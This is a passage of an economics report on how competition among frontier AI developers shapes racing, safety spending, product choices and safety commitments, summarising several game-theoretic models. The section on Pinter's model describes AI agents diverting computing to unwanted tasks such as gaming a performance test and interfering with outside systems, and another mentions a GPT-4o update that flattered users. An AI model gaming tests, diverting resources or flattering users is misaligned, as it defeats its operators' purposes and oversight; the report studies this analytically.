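A developer that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes too long to notice, both may race until there is a disaster. If it notices sooner, both eventually stop, but each would rather the other stopped first, so they stop too late, by roughly the same order as the average delay in noticing.

When the hazard is constant and already higher than a, Fudenberg and Koh can calculate how long is too long. Perpetual racing can sustain itself if the average delay exceeds

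(h − a + b)/(ra)

where b is the rate at which a rival's progress erodes profit and r is the discount rate. In their numerical example, h is 100%, a is 50%, b is 25% and r is 10%. If those are yearly rates, the limit is 15 years, which is far longer than a frontier developer could hide a complete stop.

Doubt about the rival's intentions is a much greater obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that some developers would never stop, and that neither side knows which kind it is facing. In the table, the figures are the same, but each developer believes there is only a 9% chance that the other would ever stop.

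| Average time to notice a stop | Result for two developers willing to stop |
|---|---|
| Three years | They may stop together at once or race forever |
| One year | They race forever |
| Six months | Stopping first starts to pay, so they may stop |

Faster detection makes the outcome worse between the first and second rows, because a developer loses less by waiting for proof, and so neither will stop until it has seen the other do so. A developer is willing to stop first and rely on its rival to follow only when detection is faster still. Trust matters more here than the speed of detection. If each developer sees an even chance that the other would stop, and detection takes six months, two willing developers have less than a 1% chance of racing forever.

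In a war of attrition, a mission-driven developer gains from convincing rivals that it will never give up. But if it wants them to stop developing more dangerous models, it has to convince them that it would stop too. It could pledge to stay in business and to restrain its development as long as rivals restrain theirs, but they might have trouble telling these promises apart.

### If developers can pause and resume

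*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any time, without taking the extreme step of giving up development for good. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the developers' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced developer is ahead of what safety research can handle. Developers "pace" when they advance together at the speed of safety research.

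The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate that summarises how dangerous racing would be:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and the developers cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With a at 30%, b at 20% and g at one half, the two cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year. Between them, both developers would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. That loss is small, but enough to deter a developer that maximises profit. A mission-driven developer might accept it, but if the rival would race regardless, it would gain only a temporary safe period.

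Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from one half to three quarters halves both cutoffs, because developers can then advance quickly without taking the risk. A mission-driven developer could therefore help by doing safety research that its rivals can use, even if they don't follow its example.

Developers also keep their newest models private for a time, which makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive. Suppose the hazard is a constant 6% a year whenever developers are ahead of safety research, the discount rate is 15%, and the other figures stay the same. Pacing is then sustainable only if developers can hide their progress for no more than about a year. At a hazard of 5.5%, the limit falls to six months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable no matter how long they can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from outside groups,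 such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay by working inside the companies and reporting on unreleased models.

In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for pacing the frontier, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. An assessor can infer little about any of their companies' λ from this, because in both the middle and upper ranges even a developer that cares only about profit would prefer that everyone paced. Critics also warned that government intervention could protect established companies, which would give those companies another commercial reason to want it.

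### Gan's estimate of the cost of racing

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster developers advance when they race than when they must all follow the same rule. The estimate covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

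The main inputs are scenario assumptions, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- There are three identical developers.
- Racing developers put 50% of their computing into capability research and 5% into safety.
- At that speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.
- Computing capacity doubles every six months.
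- Half of the industry's value at the end is a prize for the commercial leader.

Gan then asks how much less hazard would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. For each of N racing developers, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)w

where r is the monthly discount rate, w is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. Under a rule that binds everyone, the answer is only r, because no developer gains or loses ground. With Gan's figures, a racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard for a month's delay, and the industry as a whole requires only 0.25.

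| Case | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, one of them very cautious | 35% at the other two | 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
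| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months is an input. Only the 69 is a result, and it comes from a rule that almost halts capability research and relies on growth in computing to make up for it. Governments and companies are unlikely to agree to such a rule. The rule that allows a year's delay is more realistic but achieves much less.

Because Gan also chose κ to make developers race at the assumed speed, the model can't show that competition for the prize drives real developers. It shows only that discounting and shared danger would not be enough to explain such a fast race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance to 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

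### One cautious developer among three

If a rule makes one of the three developers in Gan's model cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The comparison with two developers is more useful for judging a new entrant. With two commercial developers, the chance of catastrophe is 53%. It rises to 57% if a very cautious third developer joins them, and to 75% if the third is a commercial developer that races. A cautious developer that enters in place of a commercial one therefore lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. The four-point rise from 53% to 57% is too small to establish that a cautious entrant does any harm, because part of it comes from the way Gan rescales each developer's danger when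 the number of developers changes.

Rivals might not slow down at all. A developer that holds back improves the others' odds of winning. This gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also make additional speed more valuable. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down if

prize/stake > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is lower. The stake is what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With three developers, the prize must be more than three times the stake, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary, so rivals respond only to large cuts. The prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals slow down is therefore less secure in a crowded market, or in one where coming second still pays well.

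In Gan's model, developers also speed up as safety improves. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. This partly offsets the benefit of sharing safety research, but most of the gain remains.

In Gan's model, if every developer released its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. This works only if they all publish everything. A single mission-driven developer that publishes its methods helps its rivals catch up while they keep their own work secret, so it may well speed up the race. Gan also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the same findings.

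### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
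- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to review the findings

Regular meetings between the companies are meant to produce shared safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as before. It could still reduce the danger by making developers spend more on safety. In the model, raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 25% at all three developers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The developers also move all their remaining computing from customers to capability research, so they race faster than before. Under a common rule on speed, the same 25% share for safety would cut the chance to 4%.

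Audits might slow developers more than this suggests. If an auditor found a serious problem, the board committee could delay the model by months by refusing to approve it until the company fixed the problem. Gan doesn't model how such oversight would work. But the companies have promised only to be audited, so a developer under pressure could release a model without waiting for a favourable result.

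The accord could also make pacing easier if auditors told competitors how far each company's unreleased models had advanced. But it doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so most of the problem of hidden progress would remain. Agreeing on speed at the regular meetings could expose the companies to antitrust claims. Gan argues that safety and research-pacing standards differ from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them would be harmless.

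### Releasing too early or waiting too long

A developer can be careful about what it builds and still rush its release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical developers whose products may be unsafe. Each can release its product immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or first test it privately for one period. A developer that releases before its rival keeps most of the market afterwards. An unsafe product leaves the market after one period, and its developer pays for some of the harm.

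Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion a period, an unsafe one costs its developer $3.7 billion, and the chance that a product is unsafe is 25%. Releasing without testing loses $175 million on average. With perfect testing, the two developers would have the highest combined earnings if both waited to test before releasing.

But suppose the first to release keeps 80% of the market instead of half. The extra 30% is valuable only if both products turn out to be safe. If the risks are unrelated, there is a 56% chance of that, so being first is worth $169 million, which is not enough to make either developer go first. If the products use similar methods and tend to fail together, the chance that both are safe might rise to 66%. Being first is then worth $197 million, and both developers release untested products, so neither gains a lead.

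Even when their risks are unrelated, both developers may release early if each expects the other to. Sharing the market halves a developer's average loss to about $88 million, less than it would lose by letting its rival get ahead. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

A developer that credibly refused to release untested products would remove that fear. In the example with unrelated risks, its rival would wait too, but with similar products, the rival would release early and take most of the market. One developer's caution is therefore more effective when being first matters less or the two products differ more.

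In the same model, developers can also release too little. If testing is unreliable and both products would fail for the same reason, each developer would like the other to release first and find out whether they do. Both may then hold back a product that would probably have been worth releasing. Waiting therefore does not show that a developer is more socially minded, since it may be letting its competitor take the risk.

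Choi and colleagues show that the right level of liability for each developer is

D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm from an unsafe product and C is consumers' benefit for each dollar of profit from a safe one. This makes the two developers' joint interests match society's. It doesn't stop them from racing each other, so Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation of early release.

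### Funding the careful developer

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reports that a donor or government can't always reduce the danger by funding the most safety-conscious developer. The finding comes from a model that the paper's author, quevivasbien, built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. In the model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and the price of computing determines how much they can buy.

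Subsidizing the careful developer makes it a stronger competitor, and its less careful rival may take more risks to catch up. If the rival got the subsidy instead, the careful developer would be less inclined to respond by cutting safety. In some cases, the total danger is therefore lower when the subsidy goes to the less careful developer. Subsidizing the careful developer is usually better if its rival believes there is almost no risk of disaster, because that rival has few precautions left to cut.

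The size of the subsidy also matters. A developer with an overwhelming lead can afford to spend heavily on safety, but a small lead can produce a worse result than an even contest because the developers behind think they can still catch up. A modest subsidy generally does more good if it goes to the developer already ahead. Giving a few billion dollars to a mission-driven developer that is behind might improve its performance just enough to make the race closer.

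quevivasbien suggests that giving discounts to developers that pass a safety audit would probably be better than subsidising anyone unconditionally. A funder could apply the same idea by paying for safety research or computing that a developer can use only for safety, though the developer might then move its own money from safety to performance.

### How far the models apply to a mission-driven developer

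| Model | Who competes | What each chooses | What a cautious rival does | Developer with different aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Several teams of differing capability | How much safety to give up for speed | Becomes more likely to lose | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Several developers with limited budgets | Spending on speed or safety | Slows the others if they believe its commitment | Yes, as a safety-first public project |
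| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two developers with the same profit function | When to stop for good | Can bring about a joint stop if the other sees and trusts it | Only a rival that never stops |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two developers with the same profit function | Speed at every moment | Can sustain joint pacing if the other expects it | No |
| Gan | Usually three identical developers | Share of computing for capability research | Slows the others partway, or not at all | No, though one may have to hold back |
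| Choi and colleagues | Two identical developers | When to release | May remove the fear of missing out, or lose the market | No |
| quevivasbien | Developers that can differ in costs and concern about safety | Spending on safety or performance | May provoke risk-taking if it gets a subsidy | Yes |

Only the public project and the safety-conscious developer in the subsidy model come close to a developer with λ above zero. To use the other models, an assessor has to assume that rivals respond to a cautious developer's actions, not its motives. That is reasonable if the developer has already slowed down, but less so if it has only promised to, because its motives affect whether anyone believes the promise. Gans's model includes a mission-driven developer but treats the danger of each product as fixed, so it can't show how competition changes spending on safety.

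A new developer's effect depends partly on where its money and researchers would otherwise go. If they would go to a commercial developer, a cautious entrant probably makes the race slower and safer. If they would leave the industry, the entrant is an additional competitor, and it reduces the danger only if its caution changes what the others do.

A cautious developer's effect also depends on its position in the race. Rivals have most reason to respond to a developer that could win. A cautious developer far behind the frontier can advance slowly without changing anyone's odds, so it has to influence others through safety research that they adopt. One that is close behind may be the most dangerous to fund, because a little more money makes the race tighter and gives the developer itself more reason to take risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, careful teams lose to less careful ones of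 similar ability, and in the race experiment described earlier, people took more risks after a competitor had.

An assessor should also check whether rivals can verify the developer's restraint and would gain by matching it. Rivals could verify a published limit on computing for capability research if outside evaluators were able to confirm it. Whether they would gain by matching it depends on how many developers are racing. With two leading developers, a verified slowdown by one has a fair chance of slowing the other, but with six or more, including some abroad that no American agreement covers, it mostly improves the others' chances of winning. A cautious developer in that larger market would do more for safety by helping to secure a rule that binds its rivals than by slowing down alone.

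## Which products and research the competition favours

Two developers can advance at the same speed but build different things. One might put most of its researchers on coding agents, the other on medicine or on ways to check what a model is doing. To see how a rival affects this choice, an assessor should compare how a developer divides its computing and staff among projects with how it would divide the same budget if the rival didn't exist. Doubling spending on every project in response to the rival would change the pace of the work, while moving people from medicine to coding would change what gets built.

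Developers rarely publish this division, so the assessor has to estimate what each project would earn, then check the estimate against the products a developer has launched, delayed or refused.

### Why competitors choose the same projects

A company choosing a research project cares about how much of the value it can keep and how soon it can finish. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that this distorts the choice. Companies race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they take on difficult work when they can capture more of its value to society. Patents and prizes may not correct this, because they reward a company for what it discovered without accounting for what it could have discovered instead.

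Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that companies crowd into the most rewarding areas even if they keep the full value of every discovery. Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. Suppose solving the first is worth $10 billion and solving the second $6 billion. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50% chance of solving it. Two working on the same problem have a 75% chance between them, and each is equally likely to get the reward.

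If both researchers choose the first problem, each expects to earn $3.75 billion. Either would expect only $3 billion from switching to the second problem, so neither switches. Yet they would produce $8 billion on average if they split up, compared with $7.5 billion if both work on the first problem. A third of what a researcher expects to earn by joining the other on the first problem comes at the other's expense. Patents don't prevent this, because they cover solutions and nobody owns an unsolved problem.

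Larger rewards can make the distortion worse. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, studied drug development during the Covid-19 pandemic. High payoffs drew in more companies, and the added competition pushed companies towards less promising inventions that they could finish sooner. The researchers estimate that a planner would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines in the first half of 2020. Most of that gap arose because a company couldn't capture a vaccine's full value, but racing alone caused part of it.

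AI developers similarly converged on coding. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, followed by OpenAI with a new Codex in May, Google with Gemini CLI in June and xAI with Grok Code Fast 1 in August. This doesn't prove that too many of them chose coding, since coding agents also speed up a developer's own research and their users pay well. Hopenhayn and Squintani's result also holds only if teams working on the same problem partly duplicate each other's work. If they don't, and can switch projects without loss, all teams should solve the most valuable problem first and then move on to the next.

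### Where a mission changes the choice

In the two-problem example, a researcher who takes the second problem gives up $0.75 billion. A mission-driven developer would accept that loss if it valued the social benefit at more than $0.75 billion. Its commercial rival would then have the first problem to itself and expect $5 billion instead of $3.75 billion. A mission-driven developer therefore raises its rival's profits when it takes up neglected research and lowers them when it cuts prices.

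Acemoglu (2010) argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* that markets neglect work that will pay only later. Until the 2000s, nearly all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, although many people expected alternatives to have a large market one day. A company that improved the electric car early could expect someone else to overtake its design before many customers wanted electric cars.

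In Acemoglu's simplest model, a scientist divides time between a technology on sale now and one that may replace it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of replacement, each discovery improves quality by 50%, and the chance of a discovery rises with the square root of the time spent on it. The table shows how much time goes to the future technology.

| Chance that others soon improve on the discovery | Share of time the scientist chooses | Best share for society |
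|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 11% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 14% |

When others overtake discoveries more often, the scientist almost abandons the future technology. But the technology becomes more valuable to society, because later improvements build on the early work. New AI models overtake old ones quickly, so AI developers are probably closer to the second row. We should expect them to do little commercial research on, for example, new designs that can't yet match today's models.

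Acemoglu finds that researchers who don't maximise profit partly correct this bias, as do researchers with unusual skills or beliefs. A mission is one source of such variety, but it helps only if it directs research away from what already sells. If a developer decides it must lead in coding to pay for safety research, most of its staff will work on the same problem as its rivals' staff. An assessor looking for the mission's effect should exclude the coding work and check which of the developer's other projects commercial rivals also fund.

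### What each source of revenue rewards

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's internal use. It predicts that businesses and governments will be more risk-averse than consumers, who often can't judge a product's safety and don't bear all the harm it causes. The table extends the comparison to advertising.

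| Source of revenue | What it rewards | Demand for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and business agents | Long, valuable tasks done reliably | Fairly strong where mistakes cost the customer money |
| Consumer subscriptions | A product people enjoy and keep using | Weak, because users can't easily judge it |
| Advertising | Frequent use by as many people as possible | Mostly limited to what would embarrass advertisers |
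| Government contracts | Security and reliability on the government's terms | Strong, except where safety means limits on use |
| Internal use | Faster research | Depends on the developer |

Anthropic's business customers mostly pay by usage, so the company earns more from an agent that works for hours than from a chatbot that answers a question. Customers will stop paying if much of the work is wrong. This market rewards reliability but gives a developer little reason to build for people who can't pay.

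Consumer products can reward developers for winning users' approval at the expense of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, explaining that it had put too much weight on their short-term feedback. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) predict that entertainment will become a primary business model for the large AI companies, because sales of workplace tools may not repay their investment. They cite an estimate that Character.AI had 20 to 28 million monthly users in 2025, about 53% of them under 25. But Character.AI kept millions of users while relying more on other companies' models, so success in this market may depend more on a chatbot's personality and low running costs than on frontier research.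 OpenAI's experience also counts against the prediction. It launched Sora, a video app similar to TikTok, in 2025 and announced its closure the following March as it shifted towards coding and business products. When computing power is scarce, a company can drop a popular product to make room for one that earns more per chip.

The three leading Western developers have made different choices about advertising:

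- OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and its cheapest subscription. It promised that they would not influence answers.
- Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads.
- Google began testing ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, in May 2025. Demis Hassabis said the following January that it had no plans for them in its Gemini app.

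OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each made a choice about advertising in their AI products that fits their existing business. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people for free, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Google already earns most of its money from ads in its other products. Anthropic may sincerely dislike advertising, but its refusal is weak evidence of a mission because it loses little revenue by refusing.

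A developer's internal use of its models has no outside customer, and CNAS warns that it can hide misuse and misalignment from governments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software. The company withheld the model from public release, giving up sales at least for a time. But a developer can still use a withheld model to build its successor, so an assessor should also ask about internal use.

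### What refusing military work cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract at stake was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's was to run for two years, so it would have brought in at most about $100 million a year. That is 2% of the company's 2025 revenue and 0.15% of its annualized revenue as of the third quarter of 2026.

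The supply-chain designation threatened much more, because it also gave defence contractors a reason to drop Claude. Eldar and Ørberg point out in Bloomberg Government that some of Anthropic's investors and customers work on defence projects. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March 2026 that the government's actions could reduce that year's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was asking the court to block the designation, so it had reason to choose a high figure. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so any loss would not be visible in the totals. The cost could plausibly be between $100 million and several billion dollars a year.

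The refusal had less effect on what the Pentagon could buy. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. OpenAI said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The government had just rejected Anthropic's limits on both, so the two companies' terms probably differ in wording or enforcement.

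A year earlier, in February 2025, Google had removed a possible obstacle to such work by dropping from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In the announcement, Hassabis cited global competition for AI leadership. For a commercial developer, giving up the pledge opened a market, so keeping it would have been some evidence of a λ above zero.

### When customers pay for safety

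Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer whose customers are competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use an AI chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. The developer loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. Each agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the developer's safety work and k is the agency's own. ρ, which is below 1, measures how well the developer's general work carries over to the agency's needs, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as safety work increases. b is the cost of accidents that safety work can prevent, and a is everything else.

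A developer may do too little safety work because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $20 million of safety work would save ten agencies $3 million each. The work is worth doing, since it saves $30 million in total. But if the developer's bargaining power lets it collect only 40% of the savings, it collects $12 million and doesn't do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for it, but each negotiates separately. With 20 agencies, the developer would collect $24 million and go ahead. A developer with many customers therefore has more reason to invest in safety, because the same work serves all of them.

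A developer can also collect less by charging per token than by charging a fixed fee. A per-token fee raises the agency's cost per sale, so it hurts the agency more than a fixed fee that brings in the same amount. When many customers sell nearly identical products, Tsoy's formulas imply that charging per token almost halves the developer's share of the savings. Most of Anthropic's income comes from per-token fees, which reward safety less than fixed fees in this model.

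Competition generally makes each agency spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help it win business from the others. Competition also leaves the agencies with less profit to protect, and under some conditions total safety spending falls.

Tsoy argues that rival developers would lower fees without changing safety spending, provided that customers find it costly to switch. If customers use open-weight models instead, each business has to make its own copy safe, and total safety is generally lower because no developer is paid to do the safety work they all need. A mission-driven developer could fill this gap by doing that work before releasing its weights.

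In the model, a law that moves existing liability from customers to the developer has no effect, because the developer raises its fees by the same amount. New liability increases safety spending if safety work can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the product less profitable, and safety spending may fall.

All this applies to accidents that hurt the customer. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and a travel agency has little reason to pay for protection against someone else using the same model to make a weapon.

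### Risks that customers share

Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines a risk that falls partly on the customer and partly on everyone. Companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the owners didn't want, such as gaming a performance test. In Pinter's model, an agent's objective includes both the company's profit and a score from the unwanted task.

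Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less, but only if profit is part of its objective.

Diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every company, for example if agents interfere with systems outside their own firm. This risk lowers expected profit but not the agent's score, which makes diversion relatively more attractive. In one of Pinter's examples, agents could end up diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity under the same conditions. By the paper's formula, the chance of the common loss is 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. If everyone expects a loss, useful work is worth little, so agents divert more and make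 the loss likely.

These numbers are only illustrative. Pinter also prompted frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

A customer has good reason to pay for an agent that doesn't waste computing, but almost no reason to pay for a lower chance of a loss that everyone shares, because one company's agents barely change that chance. Pinter finds that companies could all benefit if they together shifted a little money from AI capacity to verification. Spending more on verification without reducing capacity doesn't always help, because wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable.

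Business demand can therefore support a good deal of safety work even at a developer with no mission. To show that its mission adds something, a developer should be able to point to safety work that protects outsiders and that its customers wouldn't pay for.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards the company will apply to models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that withholding a capability protects people less once it is available elsewhere.

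In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to the company's other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because it no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

Anthropic made smaller changes to its policy before rewriting it in February 2026. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new danger level before its models reached the level below, calling the promise unnecessarily complex. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified this by saying that the relevant threats came mainly from users who got round the safeguards, not from employees stealing the model.

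Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy removed the central promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that one company might not be able to reach the next levels alone. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

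Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
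| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards. Caution would disadvantage Anthropic most in that situation, which it also gives as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement.

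Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

The case for Anthropic is stronger than this suggests. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. Since April 2026 it has also let its trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and required the trust to approve the reviewers. Under its current policy, the company commits to less restraint than before but more disclosure.

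However, Anthropic kept the pause commitment while complying required little sacrifice and removed it before complying would have required a large one. A commercial developer that wanted a reputation for safety could have done the same. OpenAI's clause raises a similar objection because it allows weaker safeguards just when competition makes strong ones a disadvantage. Both companies have kept some minimum protections that don't depend on what rivals do, and these are better evidence of a mission than the conditional promises.

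### What happened to missions in other industries

*Competition and Microfinance* (2005), by the economists Craig McIntosh and Bruce Wydick, models charitable lenders that want to reach as many poor borrowers as possible and use profits from better-off borrowers to cover losses on the poorest. Suppose a lender earns $20 a year from each of 100 better-off borrowers and loses $10 on each poor one. It can afford to serve 200 poor borrowers. If a competitor forces its profit on each better-off borrower down to $5, it can afford to serve only 50. The better-off borrowers get cheaper loans, but most of the poor borrowers lose theirs, even though the lender's aims haven't changed.

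An AI developer that pays for free access or safety research from its coding profits is vulnerable in the same way. The developer in the base example earns $1.2 billion a year more than it needs to break even, and could spend that on a mission. A 10% price cut with no change in volume would leave only $0.2 billion. Anthropic currently charges several times its serving cost, so it can afford a lot of unprofitable work. Its conduct today is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a price war.

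Hospitals provide more direct evidence, because American nonprofit and for-profit hospitals often compete for the same patients. In a 2000 study, the economist Mark Duggan examined a California programme that paid hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. Private nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded similarly, attracting the most profitable of these patients away from public hospitals. The nonprofits mostly added the money to their financial assets.

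Other studies have found some differences between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. Jill Horwitz reported in 2005 that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services such as open-heart surgery, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as emergency psychiatric care, and nonprofits were in between. In 2009 Horwitz and Austin Nichols found that nonprofits in areas with more for-profit hospitals offered a more profitable mix of services. In a 2002 review covering about 38 million patients, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues estimated that the risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones, a small difference that differences between the patients might partly explain.

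The hospital evidence suggests that a mission modestly affects which services an organisation offers, and less so when commercial competitors are nearby. AI developers probably face more pressure than hospitals, because a frontier developer has to raise money for a new model every year or two, while a hospital can use the same building for decades.

### Signs that a mission constrains decisions

| What to check | The mission constrains decisions if | The mission only describes them if |
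|---|---|---|
| Refused business | The developer turns down customers in its main market | It gives up markets it barely serves |
| Changes to promises | They follow new evidence about the risk | They come just before a promise becomes expensive |
| Conditions for acting | An outsider can decide that they have been met | Only the developer can |
| Popular but harmful features | It removes them and accepts lower use | It removes them only after public criticism |
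| Safety work that customers don't pay for | Its share of computing holds up when profits fall | It is the first thing the developer cuts |

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which is stronger evidence of its willingness to refuse business than its decision on advertising. Dario Amodei later said that this had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. These were customers for its main product, and it earned only $4.6 billion in 2025. The decision also fitted US policy and kept a leading model away from potential rivals, so the mission may not have been the only reason for it.

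Precise rules make all of these signs easier to interpret. Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were specific enough for the Pentagon to know what the company would refuse. "Beneficial AI" is much vaguer, and Eldar and Ørberg note that boards have considerable discretion in deciding how commercial activity advances it. An assessor should ask a developer to name in advance a profitable product that it would refuse to sell because of its mission.

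The last row of the table needs figures that developers don't usually publish. A funder or regulator with enough influence should ask for quarterly figures on the share of computing that goes to safety research, excluding work customers requested. The figures should begin while the developer is doing well, to provide a baseline for when its margins fall.
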